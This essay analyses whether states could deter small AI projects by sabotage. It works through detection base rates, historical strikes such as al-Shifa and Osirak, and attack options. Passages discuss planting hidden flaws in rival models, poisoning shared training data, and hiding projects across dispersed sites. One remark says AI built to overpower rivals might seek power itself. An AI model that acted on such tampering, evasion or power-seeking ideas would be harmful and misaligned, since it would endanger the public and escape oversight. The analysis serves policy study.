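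A state could draw a red line at what a builder does, what the builder's system can do, or how much hardware the builder has gathered. Dan Hendrycks prefers to draw it at an activity, the intelligence recursion. In a post that Abecassis quotes in MIRI's essay, Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and thinks rivals could detect and disrupt it.

Abecassis replies that a state that waits for automated researchers to start work is reacting at the last possible moment. The step from an acceptable use, such as AI that writes software on its own, to a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal could be very short. A builder could also use "salami slicing," advancing in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work can rise gradually until no person is needed.

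Moving the line back to dangerous capabilities causes other problems. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if its developers didn't intend that. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and they can make a finished model more capable by training it further or giving it tools. If they don't know whether their next model will cross the line, a foreign government is unlikely to know either.

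Abecassis would rather draw the red line at hardware because it is easier to count. But a line low enough to cover a dangerous system that needs little compute would also cover many companies, universities and cloud providers that have ordinary reasons to own a thousand chips. The deterrer would have to threaten all of them or find another way to identify the ones building dangerous AI.

### What chips and buildings reveal

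In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that MAIM relies too much on compute, chips and data centres as signs of progress. He describes two ways these signs could mislead. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model architecture because the data centres had not changed. He wants governments to also track algorithms, architectures, more efficient ways of learning from data, talent and energy.

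His example of a missed advance is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. The example is weak because DeepSeek had published a detailed account of the underlying model, V3, the month before, and anyone who read it could have seen that the company was close to the frontier. R1 shows that governments can overlook a public advance, but a builder who feared sabotage would presumably publish nothing.

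Arnold also worries that progress could come in sudden jumps. A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. A government that suspects a breakthrough can wait for better information, or it can attack at once if it fears domination more than retaliation. Each side knows that the other is making this calculation, so each has a reason to attack first.

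A small AI project leaves a state less time to investigate, which makes waiting riskier. But if the state can't find the project, it gains little by attacking early unless it is willing to attack something else.

He also doubts that any intelligence service could follow every American laboratory developing frontier models, since there are at least a dozen, many working at several sites. If a dangerous system needed only a thousand chips, most of its potential developers would be outside these laboratories. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes AI-assisted inspections for such a case, but Arnold objects that they depend on tools that do not exist yet and might arrive only after AI had passed the critical thresholds.

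He adds that spying on a rival's project is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets. For a system that needs little compute, the two could be nearly the same, because the method would be the hardest part to obtain. A spy who learned enough to prove that a project was dangerous might also be able to copy it.

### Demanding inspections under threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage as leverage to get inspections, which Abecassis considers circular. The deterrer threatens to attack if it sees a violation, but it can't see one without inspections, and it gets inspections only if the threat works. To avoid this problem, the deterrer would have to threaten targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI. Abecassis says such threats appear to be unprecedented, and he expects states to resist them as blackmail.

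A simpler option for large sites is to make refusing inspections the red line. The deterrer knows where such a site is and will notice if its inspectors are turned away. It doesn't know where small projects are, so it would have to demand access to every building that might hold a thousand chips, and few governments would agree to that.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer several of these objections. They say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. If that proves wrong, inspections could still help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. They agree that a line at something as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they expect talks to make a somewhat ambiguous line more precise. If talks failed, the builder would learn from a mild early attack that it had gone too far. They point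 out that laws often depend on loose words such as "reasonable" and still constrain people.

The legal comparison is weaker than it seems. A vague law works partly because a court hears the evidence, and the accused can answer it, before anyone is punished. A government planning covert sabotage would judge the evidence alone and might never find out if it were wrong.

The argument for keeping the red line ambiguous still has some force for small projects. A company that doesn't know what would provoke an attack may stay further from the line, particularly if it fears that an employee will reveal its work. But ambiguity only deters builders who think somebody is watching. And an attacker can't use a mild attack as a warning without knowing who is running the project.

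The argument about time is harder to judge. A recursion on a thousand chips would have far fewer automated researchers than one on a giant campus, so it might well take longer. But the extra time helps rivals only if they notice that the recursion has begun. And a builder that already has a good enough method may not need a recursion at all, only a training run that takes weeks in one room.

Arnold objects that states have poor visibility into rivals' AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would be a problem in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. They are right that abandoning MAIM wouldn't make rivals easier to see, and that frightened states might attack even without such a doctrine. This is a good argument for talks and inspections, but it doesn't make the threat of sabotage any more likely to stop a project that nobody can find.

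### One guilty site among 10,000

An invented example shows how much the number of suspects matters. Suppose 10,000 sites have enough hardware and one of them is training a forbidden system. An intelligence service has a test that catches 99 per cent of guilty sites and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. Any real test would probably be much less accurate.

The test will almost certainly flag the guilty site, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is therefore

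0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 per cent. If there were no guilty site at all, the test would still flag about 100, so the number of alarms says almost nothing about whether there is anything to find.

A second test of the same quality would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. On average, only one innocent site would fail both tests, and about half the sites that failed both would be guilty. In practice, the errors would often coincide. An innocent company that trains its own models and hides them from competitors may look suspicious on every test.

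A tip from an insider is a much easier way to raise the probability that a flagged site is guilty. Suppose an engineer reveals that the project is in one of 20 buildings, and the service is sure the engineer is right. The same test would flag 0.19 innocent sites on average, and a flagged site would be guilty 84 per cent of the time. If the service gave the tip only an even chance of being true, a flagged site would still be guilty 72 per cent of the time.

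| Situation | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 suspects, one test | 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 suspects, two unrelated tests | 1 | 50% |
| 20 suspects after a trusted tip | 0.19 | 84% |
| 20 suspects after a tip with even odds of being true | 0.2 | 72% |
| 30 giant campuses, no tip | 0.29 | 77% |

The last row assumes that one of 30 giant campuses has crossed the red line. An attacker looking for a large project starts with about as much information as it would have about a small project after a tip from a good informant.

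The builder cares about the chance of an attack on its own site. If the deterrer were willing to attack every site that failed the first test, a guilty builder would face a 99 per cent chance of being hit and an innocent one only 1 per cent, a strong reason to stay innocent. But to hit the guilty site, the deterrer would also have to wreck about 100 innocent ones, some of them probably in friendly countries, and hardly anyone would believe such a threat. If it attacked only ten of the flagged sites, chosen at random, it would hit the guilty one about a tenth of the time, and a builder who thought the prize was worth a hundred times the cost of the project would still go ahead.

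A frightened government might still attack on weak evidence if it thought that sparing a site that had crossed the red line would be much worse than destroying one that hadn't.

### The al-Shifa factory

American officials reasoned this way in August 1998. On 7 August al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The CIA had reported that soil from near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Other intelligence suggested that Osama bin Laden was helping to pay for its production.

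The 9/11 Commission found that some officials had doubts before the strike on al-Shifa. Mary McCarthy, who was responsible for intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, initially warned National Security Adviser Sandy Berger that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" before considering any options. She called the factory's link to bin Laden "rather uncertain at this point." Berger told the Commission he had thought about what might happen if they spared the factory and somebody released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later.

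Daniel Benjamin and Steven Simon, who worked at the NSC at the time, defended the decision in The New York Review of Books in December 2001. They said that, according to the CIA, EMPTA had no commercial use anywhere. They also quoted Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, who wrote that samples from other suspicious sites in Sudan did not contain the chemical. That is evidence for the test, since it suggests false alarms were uncommon. But Pillar also wrote that the intelligence did not show what role, if any, al-Shifa had played in making VX.

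Critics questioned both the sample and what it proved. Human Rights Watch (1998) noted that the sample showed only that EMPTA had been present months before the attack. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) describes tests that the factory's owner commissioned from European laboratories, which found neither EMPTA nor its immediate breakdown product in samples from the ruins. When the chemists added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, they recovered less than 2 per cent of it after five days. The breakdown product probably lasts for years, however, so its absence counts against the American claim. The owner had an obvious interest in the result, but American officials had released little about their own analysis to compare it with.

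The United States may also have hit the wrong building. The Los Angeles Times' *Sudan Link to Illegal Arms Long Suspected* (1998) reported that al-Shifa was not among the Sudanese sites that earlier reports had linked to chemical weapons. United Nations inspectors had been more interested in a smaller, more heavily guarded site elsewhere in Khartoum. In 2001 Jamal al-Fadl, a former member of al-Qaeda, testified that he had visited a different part of the city, where he was told people were trying to make chemical weapons. Benjamin and Simon find it most plausible that both places were involved, but they concede that al-Fadl's testimony raises the possibility of a mistake.

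Officials made basic errors about what the al-Shifa factory did. It made medicines for people and animals, and one review of press reports put its share of Sudan's pharmaceutical needs at 50 to 60 per cent. According to The Independent, one official told reporters that the government had seen no commercial products from the factory. Berger and members of the cabinet did not know that it made medicines, although the CIA did. The owner later sued the United States for $50 million, but the courts never tested the evidence. JURIST's *DC Circuit dismisses suit against US for 1998 executive order to bomb Sudan* (2009) reported that an appeals court upheld the dismissal because it considered the strike a political question. The 9/11 Commission said that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

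The Americans easily found and destroyed the factory, but what went on inside it is disputed. They also cited a chemical, EMPTA, that they said pointed to one particular weapon. A training run gives off heat and network traffic, but so does other computing, and it has no known outward sign comparable to EMPTA.

A disputed strike can also make the next threat less believable. The Commission thought the nature of the al-Shifa evidence, the failure to kill any terrorist leaders and the bitter politics of the time had probably affected later decisions about using force against bin Laden. But Berger told the Commission that he had not felt constrained.

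### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States may have seen a weapons programme at al-Shifa where there was none, whereas the West failed for years to see how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was. The red line in the Soviet case was clear, because the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce, test or transfer such weapons (University of Maryland presentation, 2013). The Soviet Union had joined the treaty but continued its programme in secret.

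Much of the work took place in laboratories that posed as a commercial organisation called Biopreparat. Wright (2001), in *Vladimir Pasechnik*, says it employed several thousand scientists and technicians. Western governments had suspicions, and the CIA blamed a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on weapons research. The Kremlin denied this, but a Russian president later admitted it, as The Spectator (1993) reported. Western governments did not understand the scale of the programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected in 1992.

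Even Pasechnik's evidence did not produce a quick response. Britain and the United States jointly protested in mid-March 1990, nearly five months after he defected, according to testimony in the US House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Internal documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that Soviet leaders rebuffed the protests and debated how to cover up the programme. The two governments were still challenging Russia about the programme in 1993.

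More than 14 years passed between the treaty's entry into force and Pasechnik's defection. A builder with a thousand H100s could train a 10^24 FLOP model several times in a period as long as the five months after his defection. It might also employ a few dozen people rather than several thousand, so fewer could defect.

A defender of sabotage can fairly reply that governments would move faster if they thought their survival was at stake. The United States struck al-Shifa within two weeks of the embassy bombings. An insider might also warn governments while researchers were still looking for the method, well before they trained anything dangerous. That would help most if the search took a long time and the people involved understood where it was leading.

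### Proving that nothing is there

Defectors could reveal that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed, but they could not show that Russia had ended it. *Nuclear blindness*, a later review, asked what had happened to the work at Defence Ministry sites that Western experts could not visit. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, call the situation "ambiguous and unsatisfactory" in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

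This is a problem for deterrence because a threat works only if the other side expects to be safer when it complies. A state that has given up a dangerous project gains little if it can't convince its rivals that it has done so, since they may attack it anyway.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the same difficulty affected talks on nuclear testing. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have given some assurance, but also opportunities to spy. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, says that each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept, and that neither number came from the science. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests,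 which would have needed inspections.

Setting a red line and choosing a target is easier for some weapons than for others. Daley cites a comparison by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which are fixed and distinctive, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places large computing clusters between the two, because they are easy to see but can do commercial, scientific or military work. A cluster of a thousand chips is closer to the fermenter, because it is much smaller than a frontier site and so harder to spot.

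Daley still thinks it is reasonable to monitor training compute for now, though he warns that more efficient algorithms could make an agreed limit obsolete. Detection also has to come early. He writes that if inspectors discover a forbidden run after the builder has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

He expects domestic opponents of any agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify compliance. During the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavern, which was physically possible but hard in practice. Small AI projects would give such critics a much better argument. A government with 30 large campuses could open all of them to inspectors, but if it had 10,000 small sites and opened 9,900, a thousand chips could still be running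 in any of the other hundred.

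## What destroying or corrupting the hardware would achieve

Even if an intelligence service has identified the right building, no single form of attack is likely to damage everything that makes up the project: chips, software and data, saved checkpoints, and people who understand the method. The builder can usually resume with whatever is left. A small project is easier to destroy completely than a large one, but also much easier to replace.

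### Covert tampering

In covert tampering, an attacker corrupts the data, the software or the partly trained model without the builder's knowledge, so that the finished AI system is weak or untrustworthy. The chips and any checkpoints saved before the tampering began survive.

In MIRI's essay, Abecassis argues that the damage would be modest. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice a problem well before the end and go back to the last checkpoint they trusted. If they were slow to notice, they would lose the work done since that checkpoint. At a frontier site that could mean months of work by 100,000 chips, but a run that takes a thousand chips 29 days can lose at most 29 days, plus the time it takes to find the fault.

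Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* describes damage that is harder to undo. An attacker could plant a hidden flaw in a rival's model, or just claim to have done so. A government that couldn't rule this out might not trust the model with sensitive military work, and a decisive advantage would have to come from that work. The tactic could work against a project of any size. A small builder could respond by cleaning its code and data and training again, which would cost about $1.4 million at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. But if the flaw is in something that both training runs use, the second model will have it too.

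The best argument for sabotaging small projects is that they depend on shared software and data. Small teams rarely write all their own software or collect all their own data, and they often start from models other companies have released. Barnett and Scher include poisoned training data on the internet among the methods a state might use. A fault in a popular source could reach a project even if the attacker never learns its location, so hiding would not fully protect the builder.

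Small teams may also have weaker security than the laboratories that Hendrycks and Khoja call lax, because a few dozen people with a thousand chips would probably have less time for it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that big state-backed projects could have so many AIs fixing bugs that even skilled governments would struggle to break in. A small project would have far fewer AIs for this.

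Tampering might do the most harm while a team is still looking for a method that works. LLM developers have trained many models and know roughly how a healthy run should look. Someone testing a new brain-like algorithm has no such experience, so if tampering makes the test fail, they may decide the idea was wrong, which could delay them by years.

This is a serious argument for sabotage, but it has limits. An attacker that doesn't know which team is dangerous has to put the fault where everybody will pick it up, including the attacker's own companies. The more people use the source, the more likely one of them is to find the fault and publish a correction. Targeting one team would require knowing what it uses, and a careful team could work offline with old, well-tested software. Barnett and Scher also ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since the victim may learn from each attack how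 to block the next one, until no methods are left.

Weak security also helps thieves. Barnett and Scher point out that a stable threat of sabotage needs security good enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to watch and interfere. It is hard to see how a small team could stay between those limits. If the team has a method for building a dangerous system with little compute, a thief needs almost nothing besides the method and the weights, and a stolen copy would survive sabotage of the original.

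### Overt cyberattack

An overt cyberattack shuts down a site or damages its equipment, and the attacker accepts that the builder will notice. Checkpoints kept elsewhere survive, and some of the hardware probably does too.

Abecassis doubts that such an attack could reach most of a large project's chips. The hardware may be of several kinds and belong to several organisations, and operators who saw the attack spreading could turn off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have affected. By this reasoning, a single small site would be easiest to disable completely. But if the builder rents its chips from a cloud provider, the attack would hit the provider and its other customers, and the builder could open an account elsewhere.

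Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving states with advanced cyber capabilities. Governments may be capable of more than past attacks show, because they tend to save their best tools for emergencies, and they would presumably see a rival close to superintelligence as an emergency.

### Physical strikes

Bombs and missiles can destroy the chips, the building, its cooling and its power supply, but not data the builder has copied and stored elsewhere. The weights of a model the size of Covenant-72B take up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a portable drive. A full checkpoint is several times larger because it also contains records that the training software needs, but a small project could still send one to another city every day.

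Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or continue training at another one. The largest companies have enough chips to continue elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 17 times as many as a 100,000-chip run needs. OpenAI would have to divert replacements from research or customers, but it wouldn't have to wait for new chips. An attacker would need to destroy many campuses to stop such a company.

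### Hidden copies

A builder could also run the whole project at several sites at once, so that the attacker has to destroy all of them. If the attacker finds and destroys each of n sites with probability x, independently of the others, it destroys all n with probability x^n.

Take one large site that is hard to hide. Suppose the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of identifying it in time, and a 90 per cent chance of destroying any site it has identified. Then x is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the attack usually succeeds. Now suppose there are ten small sites, and the attacker has an even chance of finding each. For each site x is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance of destroying all ten is

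0.45^10 ≈ 0.00034,

or about 0.03 per cent. On average the attacker would destroy four or five of the ten, but the builder needs only one. Even the large site's 14.5 per cent chance of survival would be enough to tempt a builder who valued the prize at a hundred times the cost.

The calculation applies only if each site can complete the project alone. Ten copies of a thousand-chip project need 10,000 chips, which a rich builder could probably get, but ten copies of a 100,000-chip frontier project would need a million. If a frontier builder instead divided 100,000 chips among ten sites and nine were destroyed, the last site would need about four years to finish a run that takes 145 days on all 100,000 chips.

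The assumption of independence is much too generous to the builder. Ten sites in one project are likely to share managers, suppliers and bank accounts, and whoever set them up knows where they all are. If that person gives the attacker a full list, the chance of destroying every site becomes 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that such an informant comes forward. The overall chance of destroying all ten is then

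0.2 × 0.349 + 0.8 × 0.00034 ≈ 0.07,

which is about 200 times higher than before. A fault in software that all ten sites use could have a similar effect. The builder can let the staff at each site know only about their own, but somebody still has to coordinate them, and every new site means more people who might talk.

Destroying one site could also make the others more likely to survive. Unless the attacker strikes them all at once, the builder will know to move the remaining hardware after the first explosion.

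### How much delay each attack buys

If the builder keeps up-to-date checkpoints elsewhere, an attack on the hardware costs it only the time needed to replace the hardware. The total time is

calendar time = running time + (number of hits × rebuild time).

The number of hits depends on how long the project can run before the attacker finds it and strikes. In the table, the running times follow from the size of each run and the number of chips, but the other times are invented.

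| Project | Running time | Time running before each hit | Rebuild time | Hits | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145 days | 30 days | 2 years | 4 | about 8.4 years |
| The same, with spare sites | 145 days | 30 days | 30 days | 4 | 265 days |
| 1,000 H100s, 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 90 days | 30 days | 3 | 379 days |
| 1,000 H100s, 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 180 days | 30 days | 0 | 29 days |

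Rebuilding could plausibly take two years if the builder has no spare sites and its rivals can block its supply of chips. A project with a thousand chips could rent replacements or buy them second-hand. The smallest run finishes five months before the attacker is ready.

The results depend heavily on the checkpoints. Without them, the builder would have to start again after every attack, and the first three projects would never finish. An attacker might gain more by corrupting the backups than by destroying another building, provided nobody noticed the corruption until the builder needed the backups.

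Delaney counts sabotage as a success if it causes a delay of at least six months. The first project in the table easily meets that standard. The second and third don't, because they lose only 120 and 90 days.

Even the estimate of an eight-year delay is probably too high, because other researchers would keep improving their methods. If the compute requirement fell sixfold a year, it would be 36 times lower by the end of the first two-year rebuild. The builder could then do the original run in 145 days with about 2,800 chips. At Byrnes's much slower rate of 1.9x a year, it would still need about 28,000. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such gains to make big data centres unnecessary eventually, so they think sabotage can slow AI but is unlikely to halt it permanently. A long delay may last only until the builder can use a small site that the attacker cannot find.

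### Attacking all compute

An attacker that can't find a small project might try to destroy all the hardware the project could use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were probably in operation. An attacker would have to destroy more than 99.995 per cent of the 20 million to leave fewer than a thousand.

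The exact total makes little difference. The error ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chips delivered by the largest makers, typically span a factor of two. If the true stock were only 10 million, the attacker would still have to destroy more than 99.99 per cent of it. The current figure is probably higher, since the stock tripled in 2025 and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. The database also leaves out gaming chips, and Byrnes thinks one of those could be enough to train a human-level system.

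Attacks that came close to this would still leave a great deal of compute:

| Share of 20 million destroyed | H100-equivalents left | What that would be enough for |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 million | more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 200 projects of 1,000 each |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 20 projects of 1,000 each |

An attacker wouldn't need to reach every chip to prevent builders from gathering a thousand of them. After a 99 per cent loss, the remaining chips would be scattered and extremely expensive, and a large buyer would attract attention. But a builder who already had a thousand chips wouldn't need to buy any.

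The damage to everyone else would also be enormous. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they use it for far more than training frontier models. Destroying all of those five American companies' AI compute would still leave nearly 6 million H100-equivalents owned by others.

Destroying chip factories would take fewer strikes, and Barnett and Scher list attacks on the chip supply chain among the more extreme forms of sabotage. A project that needed 100,000 new chips could then take much longer to rebuild. But AI chips generally last several years, so the existing stock would still be available to anyone who needed only a small part of it.

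Cutting off electricity also hurts large projects much more than small ones. A site with 100,000 H100s could hardly run without the grid, but one or two large diesel generators could supply the 1.4 megawatts that 1,000 H100s need.

The most extreme attack Delaney considers is a nuclear explosion high above a country, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that damages power grids and electronics over a huge area. He thinks a few such explosions could set American AI back by years, and that the United States probably couldn't intercept every warhead. The attacker would only have to know which country the project was in. But the attacker would be using nuclear weapons against a whole society's electrical equipment, and a copy of the project in another country would survive. A government would find it very hard to make such a threat believable over a suspected cluster of a thousand chips.

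### Escalation and harm to bystanders

Sabotage is most dangerous when milder methods stop working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles. They imagine a state striking a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system there, perhaps after the rival has started hiding its work. The conflict could then turn nuclear. Small projects would make this mistake more likely because they look so much like innocent sites.

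The victim can also threaten the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States' 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that China's leaders might rather risk American domination through AI than a nuclear war. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim may see an attack on it as more hostile than the attacker intended.

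Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race itself. They think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This is a good reason for countries to leave their large projects open to sabotage. It also suggests that a dangerous system that needs little compute could be especially destabilising, because rivals would have little hope of disrupting it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing and deterrence both increase the risk of nuclear war, and say they cannot determine which increases it more.

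Bystanders would suffer even if the conflict did not escalate. Building data centres far from cities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* and Delaney both suggest, would do little to protect people near small projects. A small cluster may be in a university or a city-centre office block, and its owner has no reason to move it somewhere easier to attack.

Many people unconnected to the dangerous project depend on the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other users probably included smaller AI companies and people working on robotics, biology and recommendation systems. About half of OpenAI's compute went to serving its products, which have around a billion users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware from cloud companies, and a small builder might rent a few racks in the same kind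 of building. A missile aimed at those racks would also destroy computers used by customers with no connection to the project.

A defender of MAIM, replying in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article, proposes that states deliberately keep their projects vulnerable as AI comes to need less hardware or less centralised hardware. They could agree to concentrate their chips in a few places, disclose what they have and avoid building bunkers. A state could enforce some of this alone, for instance by threatening any large underground data centre, but the commenter concedes that other measures would need both sides to agree. The measures would make a government's main project easier to find and to attack without hitting others, but a private builder with a thousand chips might not take part.

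### Slowing AI without stopping it

In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, players act out an international AI race. He reports that the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and that both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes could halt the work.

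Abecassis calls this a limited sample and doesn't say how many games he saw. In most such exercises, the organisers decide how much damage each attack does, so the result may reflect little more than their existing beliefs about sabotage. The games are somewhat better evidence of what people will try when playing a government, though players don't face the real consequences of starting a war. Defenders of MAIM can take some encouragement from the games, since Abecassis describes the mutual sabotage as stable.

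Delay can also be useful in itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it could give researchers time to find better ways of controlling advanced AI and societies time to prepare for it. But they warn that states under constant threat of sabotage might build AI systems meant to overpower their rivals, and that such systems could be more likely to seek power for themselves. They leave open whether the extra time would make people safer overall.

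Even if the prospect of delay deters nobody, as Abecassis fears, a state may still have good reason to attack. But three strikes on the 289-day project in the table gain the attacker only 90 days, and any of them could start a war.

Delaney estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months. He considers the case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it, and multiplies three rough probabilities: 70 per cent that China expects to be disempowered, 60 per cent that it then acts, and 60 per cent that the United States backs down. He supports the last figure partly by noting that compute is "very centralized and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy." That would no longer be true if a thousand chips were enough to build dangerous AI, and his estimate would presumably have to be lower.

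## What sabotage and strikes did to earlier programmes

There are no reports so far of a government attacking an AI project to stop it, so any estimate of how long such a project would take to recover is partly a guess. But states have attacked nuclear programmes to stop them, Iran has hit commercial data centres, and police have taken down criminal computer networks. These cases give some idea of which losses a builder could replace quickly.

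The record of attacks on nuclear programmes is short and biased. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, counts only three discriminate attacks on nuclear sites: Allied sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, and Israeli air strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. It lists covert operations and attacks during larger wars separately. States tend to attack when they expect to succeed, which makes attacks look more effective than they would be against an average target. But the most successful covert sabotage may still be secret, and a threat that worked would have left no attack to study.

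### Iraq's reactor at Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a 70-megawatt research reactor, later known as Osirak. It was an easy target to identify. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, said publicly that the purchase was a step towards an Arab atomic weapon. French technicians worked at the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, inspected it. Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores at a French plant in April 1979, but the project continued. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it started operating.

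Historians agree that the bombs destroyed the reactor and that France never rebuilt it. They disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), argues that it probably didn't. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Israel estimated that the reactor could make 8 kilograms a year, France estimated 4, Iraq 2 and the CIA 1. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to make enough for one bomb, if nobody had interfered.

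Reiter thinks somebody would have interfered if the Iraqis had tried to divert plutonium. To get enough for one weapon, they would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on site. They would also have used more fuel than ordinary research required, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have cut it off.

After the strike, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a nuclear weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in both, so the programme clearly grew, though it is uncertain by how much. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings. Iraq also stayed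 in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere.

The best argument for the strike, which Reiter attributes to Jeremy Tamsett, is that it forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium, which was harder and still unfinished when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that the reactor would not have produced a bomb by then either, because Iraqi scientists still had to solve several weapon design problems, whichever material they used. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, and secret plans for 1,000. Jafar expected enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

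*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on newer Iraqi sources and gives some support to both sides. It concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Reiter believes that Saddam had already ordered a bomb in December 1979, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability other insiders have attacked. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems safer to rely on here, though nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

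Defenders of Israel's 1981 strike can still argue that any delay was worthwhile, because Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its programme. But Israel could not have known when it struck that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later.

Iraq's change of method is the closest parallel to AI. After losing one large, visible reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium with smaller machines that it could hide. A state that lost a giant data centre would have a similar reason to pay for research into AI methods that need less compute. The research might be slow, as enrichment was for Iraq, but if it succeeded, the state's AI projects would be much harder for rivals to target.

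### Syria's hidden reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials said the following year that it had housed a nearly finished plutonium-producing reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria said it was an ordinary military building and refused to let inspectors return after a single visit in 2008. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

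Unlike Osirak, al-Kibar was secret. The Syrians hid the reactor inside a plain, boxy building and left out the usual cooling tower, so satellite images showed little that was obviously nuclear. Although the site was large, it stayed hidden for years, until Israel obtained photographs from inside and became confident about its purpose.

The strike on Syria's reactor is probably the clearest success among the nuclear cases. Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site, and nobody has shown that it tried to replace the reactor. Syria depended on a foreign supplier, and it would have been hard to ask for help rebuilding the reactor while denying that it had ever existed.

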